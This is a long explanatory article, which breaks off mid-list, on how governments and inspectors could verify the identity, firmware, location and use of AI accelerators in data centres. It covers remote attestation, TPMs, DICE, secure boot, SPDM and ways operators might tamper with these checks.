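# Verifying the integrity of AI computing hardware for governance

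## What does it mean to verify AI hardware, and who needs the proof?

Verifying AI hardware means checking claims about the machines that train and run AI systems: which chips a data centre holds, whether anyone has altered them, what low-level software controls them, where they are and what they compute. These chips are accelerators, processors built for AI computation, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in large data centres. Governments that want rules for advanced AI are interested in this hardware because it is easier to monitor and control than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026) gives three reasons for this in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them; states can deny advanced chips to a buyer; and regulators can quantify a training run by its number of arithmetic operations.

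*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, from verification, which gives grounds for believing that account. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contrasts unilateral verification, which outsiders can do alone using satellite imagery and intelligence work, with cooperative verification, in which the party under scrutiny actively helps show that it complies. Satellite imagery can reveal a large building with a new substation, but not a firmware version or whether a chip has been altered. Most evidence about hardware therefore has to come from the operator's premises, and often from the operator's own machines, even though the operator has the most reason to falsify it.

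### Four claims in one

Suppose an operator, the party that runs the hardware, declares a data centre of 10,000 accelerators. It claims that they are genuine, run approved firmware, stay at the declared site and do only permitted work. An outsider has to take this apart:

- The chips are genuine and unaltered. Each came from the stated manufacturer, and nobody has modified it since.
- The firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls each chip, is a version that the manufacturer or a regulator has approved.
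- The inventory and site are as declared. There are 10,000 accelerators, not 12,000, and they are in this building.
- The work keeps within a law, a licence or an agreement.

Each claim depends on the ones before it. If a chip is counterfeit or altered, its report on its own firmware can't be trusted, because that chip produces the report. Unapproved firmware can give a false serial number or a false count of operations, which makes both the inventory and the record of work unreliable. If the inventory leaves out 2,000 chips, an accurate record of the other 10,000 will miss whatever those 2,000 did. The *Roots of Trust* page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states the general rule that a vulnerability in any underlying component can undermine the security mechanisms that rely on it.

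Verifying the hardware doesn't prove that its use is permitted, since genuine chips with approved firmware, in the right building, can still train a forbidden model. Evidence about how chips are used depends on the integrity of the hardware only if it passes through the chips themselves. An inspector can count cabinets, and a power meter can give a rough ceiling on the amount of computation, whatever the firmware reports.

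### Why the operator's own figures fall short

Existing rules mostly rely on operators' own reports. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required reports above a compute threshold. The UK relies on voluntary evaluations. Ansari found that in all three places, the compute figures come from developers, and no independent technical mechanism exists to check them or to show that developers disclosed every relevant run.

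If each of the 10,000 accelerators sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a round number for illustration, together they reach the European threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An operator that trains a model on them for 30 days could put it under the threshold on paper by reporting only 25 days or only 8,000 chips.

The operator's logs are not sufficient proof. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI on local devices, describes server logs as self-certifying because whoever keeps the log also runs the machine where it could be edited. A cloud company can serve as an outside check on its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that such companies probably already hold enough data to verify how much compute a customer used and whether it was for training or everyday use of a finished model. But an operator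 that owns its 10,000 accelerators has no cloud company to check its claims.

An accurate report can also be incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the task into checking that declared (self-reported) uses comply and ruling out undeclared ones. Nobody can directly observe that a forbidden training run did not happen, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes proving it partly through the runs that did happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends the idea to receipts for all the work done by a set of chips. For example, 10,000 accelerators offer 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the receipts add up to 7 million, the missing 200,000 chip-hours are enough to run every chip for 20 hours. This calculation works only if the count of 10,000 accelerators is correct.

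### Hashes, keys and roots of trust

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips sign their measurements of the computation they perform, so that regulators don't have to rely on manually entered figures. Like most hardware verification, this depends on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The hash of a piece of firmware therefore works as its fingerprint. Engineers call a hash recorded by a device a measurement, and they compare it with a reference value, the hash of the approved version. Harack and colleagues describe how hashes can also be used for commitments, in which an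 operator hands over only a short string now and, if it later reveals the underlying data, can prove that the data haven't changed.

A digital signature shows who produced a message. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. It computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with only the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. An accelerator with a private key sealed inside it can sign a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, which is called an attestation. The signature proves only that someone or something with access to the private key signed that exact message. A compromised chip can therefore produce a valid signature on a false statement, and an attacker who extracts the key can sign statements without the chip.

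The checker still has to know which public keys belong to real accelerators. Certificates provide this information in short signed documents, each stating that a public key belongs to a particular device. The manufacturer typically signs the chip's certificate with one of its own keys, vouches for that key in another certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that it publishes. The checker follows this certificate chain upward, verifying one signature at a time, until they reach a key that they already hold and have decided to accept. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call this stored key a trust anchor in *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture for remote attestation.

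*Separating Intelligence from Inference* describes how an auditor can use these tools together to check whether a certain AI model produced a certain answer. The auditor first checks the certificate chain of the security chip that signed the record, then checks the signature, then compares the measurements of the system software with known-good values. The last step is to compare the hashes of the model and the answer. If an early check fails, the later comparisons are pointless.

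Verification rests on the root of trust, the small part of the device whose correct behaviour everyone assumes. NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* defines them as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions, and also as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." Birkholz and colleagues explain that the device generates no evidence about these components, so somebody else, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for them.

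### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant

All of this assumes that the private key stays in the chip and that nobody interferes with how the chip works. An operator with 10,000 accelerators in its own building has the time and privacy to extract the key or modify the chip. NIST defines *tampering* as an intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. Because the operator owns the hardware, authorisation here has to come from the law or the agreement rather than from the owner.

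A tamper-resistant device makes interference difficult, or destroys the secrets inside when it detects an intrusion. A tamper-evident device may allow interference but keeps a trace of it, like a seal that has to be broken to be opened. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses protective enclosures for accelerators and suggests that tamper evidence can be useful where inspectors can visit and misuse does not have to stop at once. The alternative is an enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

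Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard even against states, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. A state laboratory can edit the circuits of a single chip, but doing so thousands of times is economically implausible. His argument is stronger when cheating is widespread, because random inspections would probably find it. If the operator has broken the seals on 1,000 of its 10,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 30 at random has only about a 4% chance of missing them all. If it has broken only ten seals, that chance is about 97%. Ten altered chips would add little to a training run, but a key extracted from just one could be enough to sign false statements.

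### Who wants which proof, and whom they distrust

Birkholz and colleagues separate the party that checks evidence, the verifier, from the party that acts on the result, the relying party. They compare this to getting and using a passport, where a citizen shows a birth certificate to the passport office, the office issues a passport, and the immigration desk looks only at the passport. For AI hardware, the accelerators take the citizen's role, the verifier might be a testing laboratory or online service, and the relying party might be a regulator. (Papers on treaties often call the operator the prover.) One body can hold several roles. If a manufacturer vouches for the chips, publishes the reference values and runs the verification service, the relying party depends on a single company for the whole result.

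Whether a relying party can accept the manufacturer's word depends on whom it fears. A domestic regulator mainly fears the operator. It wants to know how much computation went into a model and whether every large run is on record. It has legal powers at home and can often accept the manufacturer's word. Ansari expects companies that cheat to do so mostly through software, by modifying firmware where the start-up checks are weak or by disguising workloads.

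An export licensor wants proof of where chips are and who uses them after they have been exported, and it distrusts the buyer and every reseller. US controls on advanced chips depend on someone being able to verify end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability. Better proof could allow looser export rules as well as tighter ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying what buyers do with exported chips could replace bans on whole countries.

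A cloud customer who rents some of the 10,000 accelerators worries instead that the operator's staff or software will read or alter its data. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a data owner can confirm remotely that an accelerator is legitimate and running authorised firmware before sending it anything sensitive, without having to trust the host computer. The customer relies on the manufacturer and wants to keep its data private from the operator, whereas the regulator wants to see what is happening on the accelerators.

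When one rival state inspects another, the inspecting state fears hidden work and undeclared sites, and the inspected state fears espionage. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements based on both fears for a device that records a data centre's traffic. The operator must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract the operator's secrets. Solving this problem would let states reach an agreement they otherwise could not. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

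Some chip buyers fear the manufacturer or its government. A certificate chain that ends at the manufacturer does not reassure them, because they would still have to trust the manufacturer. Inspection offers limited help because, as Harack and colleagues judge, verifying the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip is infeasible, and the techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. A back door inserted during design or manufacturing could also be in every chip of a production run, so comparing those chips would not reveal it. Fear of such back doors drives the dispute over chips sold to China that allegedly contain them, and verification features can add to that fear. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cautions that some ways of verifying workloads could enable far-reaching control and monitoring of AI chips, and suggests designs in which data are shared only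 when the owner volunteers for a check.

Honest operators also want proof. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* compares the AI market to the used-car trade before the odometer, when sellers knew far more than buyers and an honest seller could not prove that a car had low mileage. Sellers later learned to wind odometers back, and verification hardware could be tampered with too, though the paper does not pursue this parallel.

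### Aarne's verifiable data centre

Most existing proofs cover one device at a time, but operators need to make claims about a whole data centre. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a short talk in May 2025, Aarne (2025), who works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed to close this gap by having designers treat verifiability as a security property of data centres. He defined verifiability as the ability of an operator or user to make verifiable claims to third parties about how the centre is configured and what it is doing.

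Some of the necessary tools exist, but they are not yet integrated. Processors, accelerators and network chips can attest that they are genuine and carry the latest security updates. Confidential computing, which isolates running code and data inside the hardware, also lets outsiders verify which code is running in the isolated area. Aarne would extend these proofs to every part of the facility and combine them with physical evidence: tamper-evident security cameras that third parties can access, and verifiable controls on who enters. For the 10,000 accelerators, attestation would then verify the chips' identity and firmware, while the cameras and entry controls would help to show that nobody had opened or removed the machines. Ideally, the operator could prove a general fact about a model, such as its architecture, without revealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

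Aarne expects commercial demand to fund part of this, because customers trust such systems more and AI companies could continuously show regulators that they meet security requirements. States would use it with each other later. The talk gives no protocol, cost estimate or test, and Aarne lists research on attestation and physical security as work still to do. He considers standards equally important. Much of the technology exists in some form, but governments cannot mandate it or make agreements with each other about it until a precise standard specifies what a data centre has to prove.

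## How does a device prove its identity and firmware to a distant verifier?

Aarne's proposal for a verifiable data centre starts from chips that can attest to their own identity and firmware. They do this by remote attestation, a procedure much older than AI governance. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded in 1999 under another name, developed one of the two main designs for ordinary computers and later added another for smaller chips. Both work on the same principle, according to the group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024). As a device starts up, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and records the result where later software can't change it. The verifier receives these records as signed measurements and compares them with reference values.

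### Who sends what to whom

Suppose a regulator wants to know what firmware one of the 10,000 declared accelerators is running. RFC 9334 names the parts of the exchange and leaves the exact data formats to other documents. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, known as RATS (remote attestation procedures), the answer depends on five kinds of message:

- Evidence comes from the accelerator. It is a set of claims, normally signed, such as a serial number, the hashes of the firmware and whether debugging is switched on.
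- Endorsements come from the manufacturer. A typical one is a certificate for the key that signs the evidence.
- Reference values come from whoever approves the firmware, which is usually the manufacturer again.
- An appraisal policy comes from the verifier's owner. It might accept either of two firmware versions and reject any chip in debugging mode.
- The attestation result comes from the verifier, which signs it. It can be a plain yes or no, or a detailed list of findings.

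The regulator then applies its own policy. It might accept only results from the past day, and only for chips whose serial numbers are on the operator's declaration, so it can reject a chip that passed the verifier's checks.

These messages can take two routes. In the passport arrangement, the operator stores the verifier's result and can show it to several regulators. In the background-check arrangement, the accelerator sends its evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer asks a university to confirm an applicant's degree. This suits a regulator that wants to choose its own verifier or send the same evidence to two. But more parties handle the evidence, which includes the exact firmware version. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who learns that a device runs a vulnerable version can target it better.

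### A key fixed at manufacture

Before an accelerator can sign anything, it needs a private key that nobody can copy. The manufacturer can generate the key elsewhere and load it into the chip, or let the chip generate it internally. If the key comes from outside, it exists in readable form in the factory, and its secrecy depends partly on the factory's physical security. A key generated inside the chip never has to leave it. Even then, the factory must verify that the public key it certifies came from the chip, or an attacker could get a certificate for their own key.

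The Trusted Computing Group compares the resulting certificate to the serial number plate on a machine. The certificate contains the model and serial number, along with the chip's public key. Unlike a copied plate, a copied certificate is useless without the private key.

A valid certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not that it is one of the 10,000 in the declaration. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before they join its network. The company wants to admit only healthy laptops that it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A verifier can enforce this by storing the public keys of particular devices instead of trusting everything the manufacturer has endorsed. For the data centre, the verifier would need to collect 10,000 public keys when the operator makes its declaration.

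### Secure boot and measured boot

When an accelerator powers on, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer has usually fixed in read-only memory. This program loads the next stage of firmware, which loads the one after it, and so on until the chip is ready for work. At each handover, the chip can do two things that are easy to confuse.

Secure boot allows only correctly signed firmware to run. The chip permanently stores the firmware signer's public key, or a hash of that key, and checks the signature on each stage before starting it. If the signature is missing or wrong, start-up stops. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, records the hash and then runs the code whatever the hash is.

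If the operator writes firmware that under-reports the number of operations, a chip with secure boot won't run it, but a distant regulator has only the operator's word that secure boot is on. A chip with measured boot alone will run the false firmware, but the regulator will find an unknown hash in the next report. Many designs therefore use both. In Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide from a Google project for embedded software, the measurements include a hash of the keys that secure boot accepts, or zeros if the chip doesn't check signatures. They also include a value that distinguishes normal operation from debugging and recovery. A remote verifier can then tell whether the chip requires signed firmware and whose signatures it accepts.

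The first program is part of the root of trust, so nothing measures it. The Trusted Computing Group says this root can include more than that program, because a modern processor may have to load its internal microcode and set up its memory controller before it can hash anything.

### The registers of a Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, either a separate chip or a protected part of a larger one. It holds keys and a set of registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value into these registers directly. It can only give the TPM a new measurement, which the TPM combines with whatever the register already contains:

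new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two strings end to end. The register typically starts at zero when the machine restarts. After three stages with hashes m1, m2 and m3, it contains:

H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3)

One 256-bit register can therefore cover a start-up of any length. Order matters too, since measuring A then B gives a different value from measuring B then A. Machines usually spread their measurements over several registers, so that a change in one part of the start-up doesn't alter the values for every other part.

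The final value doesn't show which software ran, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement, often with a label such as the name and version of a bootloader. An attacker who controls the machine can edit this log, so the verifier recalculates the final value from the log and compares it with the register value that the TPM has signed. If someone has edited the log, the two won't match. The TPM signs with an attestation key, which it restricts so that software can't use it to sign made-up register values.

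### The layered secrets of DICE

A TPM takes space and power, so the Trusted Computing Group also designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which manufacturers can build into a chip with very little extra circuitry. The group suggests that a server might use a TPM for its operating system and DICE for the firmware in its disk or network controllers.

DICE doesn't need registers, because it mixes the measurements into the chip's secrets. Each chip contains a unique device secret, typically a random number of 256 bits. At power-on, the engine hashes the first stage of firmware and combines the hash with the device secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two formulas for this:

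first secret = H(device secret || H(first stage))

first secret = HMAC(device secret, H(first stage))

HMAC is a standard way to use a hash function with a secret key, and it protects the device secret better than a plain hash does. With either formula, nobody can feasibly recover the device secret from the result. The engine then blocks access to the device secret (normally until the next reset), erases any traces of it from memory, and passes only the new secret to the first stage.

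The first stage repeats the procedure for the second, and so on. Pigweed's version is, in simplified form:

next secret = KDF(current secret, H(next stage's code and settings))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into another without revealing the original. Each stage must destroy or lock away its own secret so the next stage can never use it.

Each of these secrets also produces a key pair. Each stage signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and hash. By the end of start-up, the chip has a chain of certificates that runs from the manufacturer through every stage of its firmware. The verifier can identify both the chip and its firmware from this chain. Two accelerators with identical firmware have different chains because their device secrets differ.

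The Trusted Computing Group is still revising its standard for this evidence, *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026). It released a draft for public review in July 2026, with a notice that nobody should design products from it.

### A three-stage boot with one altered stage

A toy hash function can show what tampering does. It combines two two-digit numbers by writing them side by side, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. For example, 41 and 26 give 4126, which leaves a remainder of 52. A real hash is much longer and nobody can reverse it, but the chaining works the same way.

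Suppose an accelerator starts in three stages: a bootloader with hash 41, the main firmware with hash 26 and a management program with hash 58. Its register starts at 00, and its device secret is 62. Someone then alters the main firmware, changing its hash from 26 to 73.

| Stage | Approved: hash | Approved: register | Approved: DICE secret | Altered: hash | Altered: register | Altered: DICE secret |
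|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | none | 00 | 62 | none | 00 | 62 |
| Bootloader | 41 | 41 | 33 | 41 | 41 | 33 |
| Main firmware | 26 | 52 | 28 | 73 | 02 | 75 |
| Management program | 58 | 20 | 45 | 58 | 64 | 89 |

The bootloader's values are the same in both cases. Altering the firmware changes the register value and secret of both the firmware and the management program, even though the management program's hash is still 58, because each calculation includes the previous result. The last register value comes from 5258 in the approved boot, which leaves 20, and from 0258 in the altered boot, which leaves 64.

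The altered firmware now controls the rest of the start-up. It could load a forged management program and record 58 anyway, so the verifier can't rely on any measurement after the first bad one. But the altered firmware can't remove the record of itself, because the bootloader measured it before it ran.

With the toy function, it could get round this by sending the register a false measurement of 14, since 0214 leaves 20, and then showing the verifier the log of an approved boot. With SHA-256, an attacker would need about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts to find a measurement that works. With DICE, the altered firmware receives the secret 75 instead of 28, so it cannot sign with the approved firmware's key, and the certificate for its own key contains the hash 73.

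### The nonce, the checks and the verdict

A signed report's signature stays valid after the firmware changes, so an operator could save one good report from each accelerator, install altered firmware and send the old reports whenever the verifier asks. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new nonce with each request, and the chip signs it together with the measurements.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to sending each chip its own nonce. The chip can add the time to its report, but this requires a clock that the operator can't adjust, which many trusted execution environments don't have. Or a central service can regularly send the same number to every chip. This saves the verifier from tracking 10,000 separate nonces, but anyone who can delay the messages can make old evidence look fresh.

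When the answer arrives, the verifier works through a series of checks:

1. It follows the certificate chain to its trust anchor and checks that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
2. It checks the signature on the evidence and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
3. If the device uses a TPM, it recalculates the register values from the event log.
4. It compares the measurements with the reference values, and the settings with its policy.
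5. It signs a result, which can include an expiry time, for the relying party.

For the comparison in step 4, a policy can accept any hash from a set or any version number within a range. Manufacturers can publish the expected measurements for each release in a signed file. RFC 9334 gives fairly little detail on how this should work, but the IETF's list of working documents, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, includes one that adds detail on reference values and endorsements.

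The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it merely logs results where nobody checks them. The verifier needs something it can grant or withhold depending on the result. A cloud customer can withhold its data, while a regulator might suspend a licence or send an inspector.

False alarms are a serious problem. The same article describes AI supercomputers with hundreds of racks and almost no spare capacity, where one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. If software bugs made one in a thousand of the 10,000 accelerators fail attestation each day, the regulator would have ten failures a day to explain, and failures from ten tampered chips could easily be mistaken for more bugs. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues,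 2026) treats a missing or badly delayed answer as a strong sign of compromise or malfunction. Ordinary network faults can also delay or block answers, so an agreement would have to specify how long a chip may go without answering.

### From a hash to source code

If an accelerator passes every check, the verifier knows that it loaded firmware whose hash is on the approved list, but not whether that firmware is secure. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's system for confidential computing, describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved firmware has a back door, or a bug that lets an attacker take control later, the chip will still report its hash correctly and the verifier will accept it.

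The approved list therefore matters as much as the chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the reference values or the appraisal policy compromises the whole process. Such an attacker doesn't need to touch the hardware. The Trusted Computing Group considers a state that forces a cloud provider to deploy compromised software. The hashes would match, but that wouldn't show that the software was trustworthy.

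Reproducible builds address part of this problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary that a chip runs. The hash in an attestation describes the binary. An outsider normally can't confirm that a binary came from particular source code, because compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different binaries. The compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or list files in a different order, and any such difference changes the hash.

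In a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences and publishes the exact compiler version and settings. Anyone with the source code can then produce the same binary, byte for byte. An outsider compiles the code, hashes the result and compares the hash with the reference value. The comparison must leave out the manufacturer's signature, which the outsider can't recreate. If the hashes match, the measurement from the accelerator corresponds to source code that a person can read. Somebody still has to read that code, and a compromised compiler could insert the same back door into everyone's copy.

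This works best when the source is public, but manufacturers often keep firmware secret. A manufacturer could let a laboratory that both sides accept build the firmware on the manufacturer's premises and confirm the hash. The Trusted Computing Group suggests two other ways to make a hash useful to a verifier. One trusted auditor could review the software on behalf of all customers, which spreads the cost. Or the vendor could publish every binary it deploys, together with a transparency log, a public record that nobody can secretly rewrite. The log stops an operator from deploying a malicious version and later hiding that it existed, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

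### Updates, old versions and cancelled keys

Every firmware update changes the hash, so the verifier has to add the new reference value before the operator begins the update, or correctly updated chips will fail verification. An operator that updates 10,000 accelerators in batches will run two versions for a while, so the verifier needs to accept both until a set date, then reject the old one.

An operator could get around a security fix by reinstalling older firmware. Suppose version 3 has a flaw that version 4 corrects. Version 3 still carries the manufacturer's valid signature, so a basic form of secure boot will accept it. The operator can reinstall it and use the flaw to run its own code on a genuine chip with genuine firmware. To prevent this, a chip can store a minimum version number that can only increase, and refuse to run anything older. Some chips record the number in fuses, because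 nobody can restore a fuse once it has blown. The minimum also stops an honest operator from going back to version 3 if version 4 turns out to be faulty. The verifier can instead remove version 3 from its list of accepted firmware, but this only detects the rollback, and not until the next attestation.

DICE helps a device recover after a flaw exposes a stage's secret. Anyone who has that secret can keep signing as the old version, and the Trusted Computing Group's hardware specification mentions impersonation as a risk. But the corrected firmware has a different hash, so it receives a new secret. Patching the code therefore gives the device a new key automatically, as Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products* explains. The attacker can't calculate the new secret from the old one, so a verifier that accepts only the corrected version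 will reject the attacker's signatures. This protection fails if the device secret itself leaks, because anyone who has it can calculate the secrets for every version.

On some chips, the manufacturer can update the DICE engine itself. Under the hardware specification, these updates aren't included in the measurements and normally shouldn't change the resulting secret. The verifier sees the same values before and after an update, so it has to trust the manufacturer's update process as part of the root of trust.

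Revocation cancels a chip's key, whatever firmware the chip runs. The manufacturer typically publishes a signed list of cancelled certificates, which the verifier consults during the certificate check. If the verifier's copy is out of date, it will accept keys that were cancelled more recently. The manufacturer must also be willing to revoke keys, and it may be reluctant if thousands of its customers' chips would fail verification the next day. Revocation is needed because secrets can be stolen from chips. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have extracted the root attestation secret from an early generation of AMD processors.

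A chip with a cancelled key may not be able to get a new one. Pigweed notes that some hardware doesn't allow the manufacturer to replace the device secret. Such a chip would compute as well as before but could no longer prove its identity, so the regulator would have to account for it another way.

### After start-up

The Trusted Computing Group's overview describes attestation as proof of software integrity "as of boot time". As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a nonce shows that the chip signed the values recently, not that it collected them recently. If an accelerator started 40 days ago and signs a new nonce today, the start-up measurements it reports are still 40 days old. Since then, an attacker may have used a flaw in the running firmware to change code in memory without altering those measurements. Asking for reports more often doesn't help if each one repeats the same values.

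The verifier could require a restart, which forces the chip to take new measurements and removes malicious code that exists only in memory. But a restart interrupts the work, and the attacker can use the same flaw again afterwards. Some systems also take measurements while they run. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, for example, hashes files as the system loads them and can add the results to a TPM register. It can reveal a new program, but not a change to one already running in memory.

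In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. With the right flips, an ordinary program can take control of the operating system without adding software to the machine's disk or exploiting a flaw in its firmware. Herrmann and colleagues found that existing attestation schemes miss this because they record the state of software, not faults in hardware. Their prototype, HammerWatch, records memory errors and signs of unusually frequent access in a hash chain protected by a TPM. An attacker who takes control can stop new entries but can't delete the earlier ones that show the attack.

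In tests on 20,000 simulated memory access patterns, HammerWatch's verifier reliably distinguished Rowhammer-like behaviour from normal use. But researchers haven't agreed on thresholds for suspicious behaviour, and memory occasionally produces errors even without an attack. HammerWatch also assumes that the TPM is secure and that the attacker has no physical access to the machine. The second assumption is false if the attacker is the operator.

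## What can be checked locally, inside the server or by an inspector on site?

Remote attestation reaches the verifier through the operator's servers and network. Local attestation takes place next to the hardware, and the term covers two kinds of check. In the first, one component inside a server checks another before they work together. In the second, a verifier travels to the data centre, connects equipment to a machine and challenges the hardware directly. A regulator has less reason to trust the first kind because the operator controls it.

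### Components that check each other

An AI server contains many small computers besides its accelerators. Network cards, disks and even power supplies run firmware. A network card with altered firmware could copy data while every accelerator correctly reports that its own firmware is approved. Many of these parts can't communicate with an outside verifier, so another component in the server has to query them. This may be the host processor, a security chip that acts as the server's root of trust, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer through which administrators control the server.

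The common protocol for these checks comes from DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers. Version 1.4.0 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) appeared in May 2025. The following February, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made the SPDM specifications an international standard. Products can lag behind: NVIDIA (2025) lists the commands of version 1.1 in its attestation guide for network devices. Those commands fit together like this:

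1. The checker and the device agree on a protocol version and on the algorithms to use. NVIDIA's devices use the SHA-384 hash function and 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures.
2. The checker asks for a hash of the device's certificate chain. If it doesn't already have that chain, it downloads and checks it.
3. The checker sends a nonce. The device signs it together with a record of the earlier messages, which proves that it holds the private key and that nobody changed those messages on the way, for example to force a weaker algorithm.
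4. The checker requests signed measurements of the device's firmware and compares them with reference values.

SPDM can also set up an encrypted connection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. When confidential computing is on, the driver on the host and a small processor inside the GPU use SPDM to agree on a secret, from which they derive the keys for later traffic. The Trusted Computing Group points out that such a connection can end inside an isolated virtual machine, so the server's main operating system can't read what passes between processor and accelerator. According to NVIDIA, a GPU in confidential computing mode that passes attestation still can't start work until the user or the control software sets it to a ready state, so a failed check can keep the GPU out of use.

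Programs on one processor can check each other without certificates. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, a protected area that the operating system can't read. To prove its identity to a second enclave, the first requests a report from the processor. The report contains a hash of the first enclave's code and an authentication code, which the processor computes with a secret key. Only the processor and the second enclave can obtain this key, so the second enclave can check the report by recomputing the authentication code. The key depends on a secret inside that processor, so a match also shows that both enclaves are on the same chip. A remote verifier can't check the report because it has no access to the key, so Intel supplies a special enclave that checks reports locally and signs evidence for outsiders.

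A regulator learns little from a message reporting that all eight accelerators in a server passed their checks, because the operator's own equipment generated it. The regulator learns more by supplying the nonce and requesting the devices' signed answers. The component that carries the messages can then delay or drop an answer but can't forge one.

### The management controller and NIST SP 800-193

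The BMC has its own processor, memory and network connection, and it keeps working when the rest of the server is off. It can restart the machine and install firmware on it. *SPDM Guide*, a developer's tutorial, describes a BMC that uses SPDM to verify GPUs, network cards, storage devices and power supplies. Gu and colleagues list the BMC as one way an attacker could reach a GPU's settings. Someone who alters the BMC's firmware could make it skip the checks, report false results or reinstall malicious code after an administrator has removed it. A claim about 10,000 accelerators is therefore incomplete unless it also covers the BMCs, which can change the accelerators' configuration.

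NIST's main guidance here is its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018), which covers BMCs, network cards, GPUs and the host's start-up firmware. Under the guidelines, a device should protect its firmware by accepting only updates with a valid signature and blocking every other way of overwriting the code. It should detect corruption by checking its firmware and critical settings, normally before using them. It should recover by restoring a good copy from a place that the corrupted firmware can't reach. A simple device may rely on another one in the machine for some of these functions.

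The scheme mainly helps owners whose servers have been attacked by outsiders. An operator that alters firmware on purpose won't want to restore the old version, so a regulator would benefit mostly from detection, and only if signed results are sent off site. Protection can also fail. In 2025, security researchers found that some management controllers would accept altered firmware because of flaws in how they validated updates.

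### A checksum against the clock

SPDM works only if a device has a private key and something trustworthy to measure its firmware. Some devices have neither, and attackers have extracted keys from others. Researchers have tried using timing instead. The verifier asks a device to compute a checksum over its own code by a deadline, using a program so efficient that there is no time for extra steps. Altered code can still get the right answer by reading from a clean copy of the original, but the extra steps make the answer late. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) names SWATT and Pioneer, two systems from the mid-2000s, as early examples. SWATT was for small embedded devices, and Pioneer was for Intel's Pentium 4 processor.

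Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, brought the method to GPUs and presented it at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference in 2023. They worked with NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the company added confidential computing to its accelerators. Their verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the host processor. It copies the checking program to the GPU and sends a random challenge to each of the GPU's 108 processing blocks, which then repeat a loop many times:

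- Read a piece of the checking program from a location that depends on the checksum so far.
- Mix that piece and its address into the checksum.
- Rewrite one of the loop's own instructions according to the new checksum.

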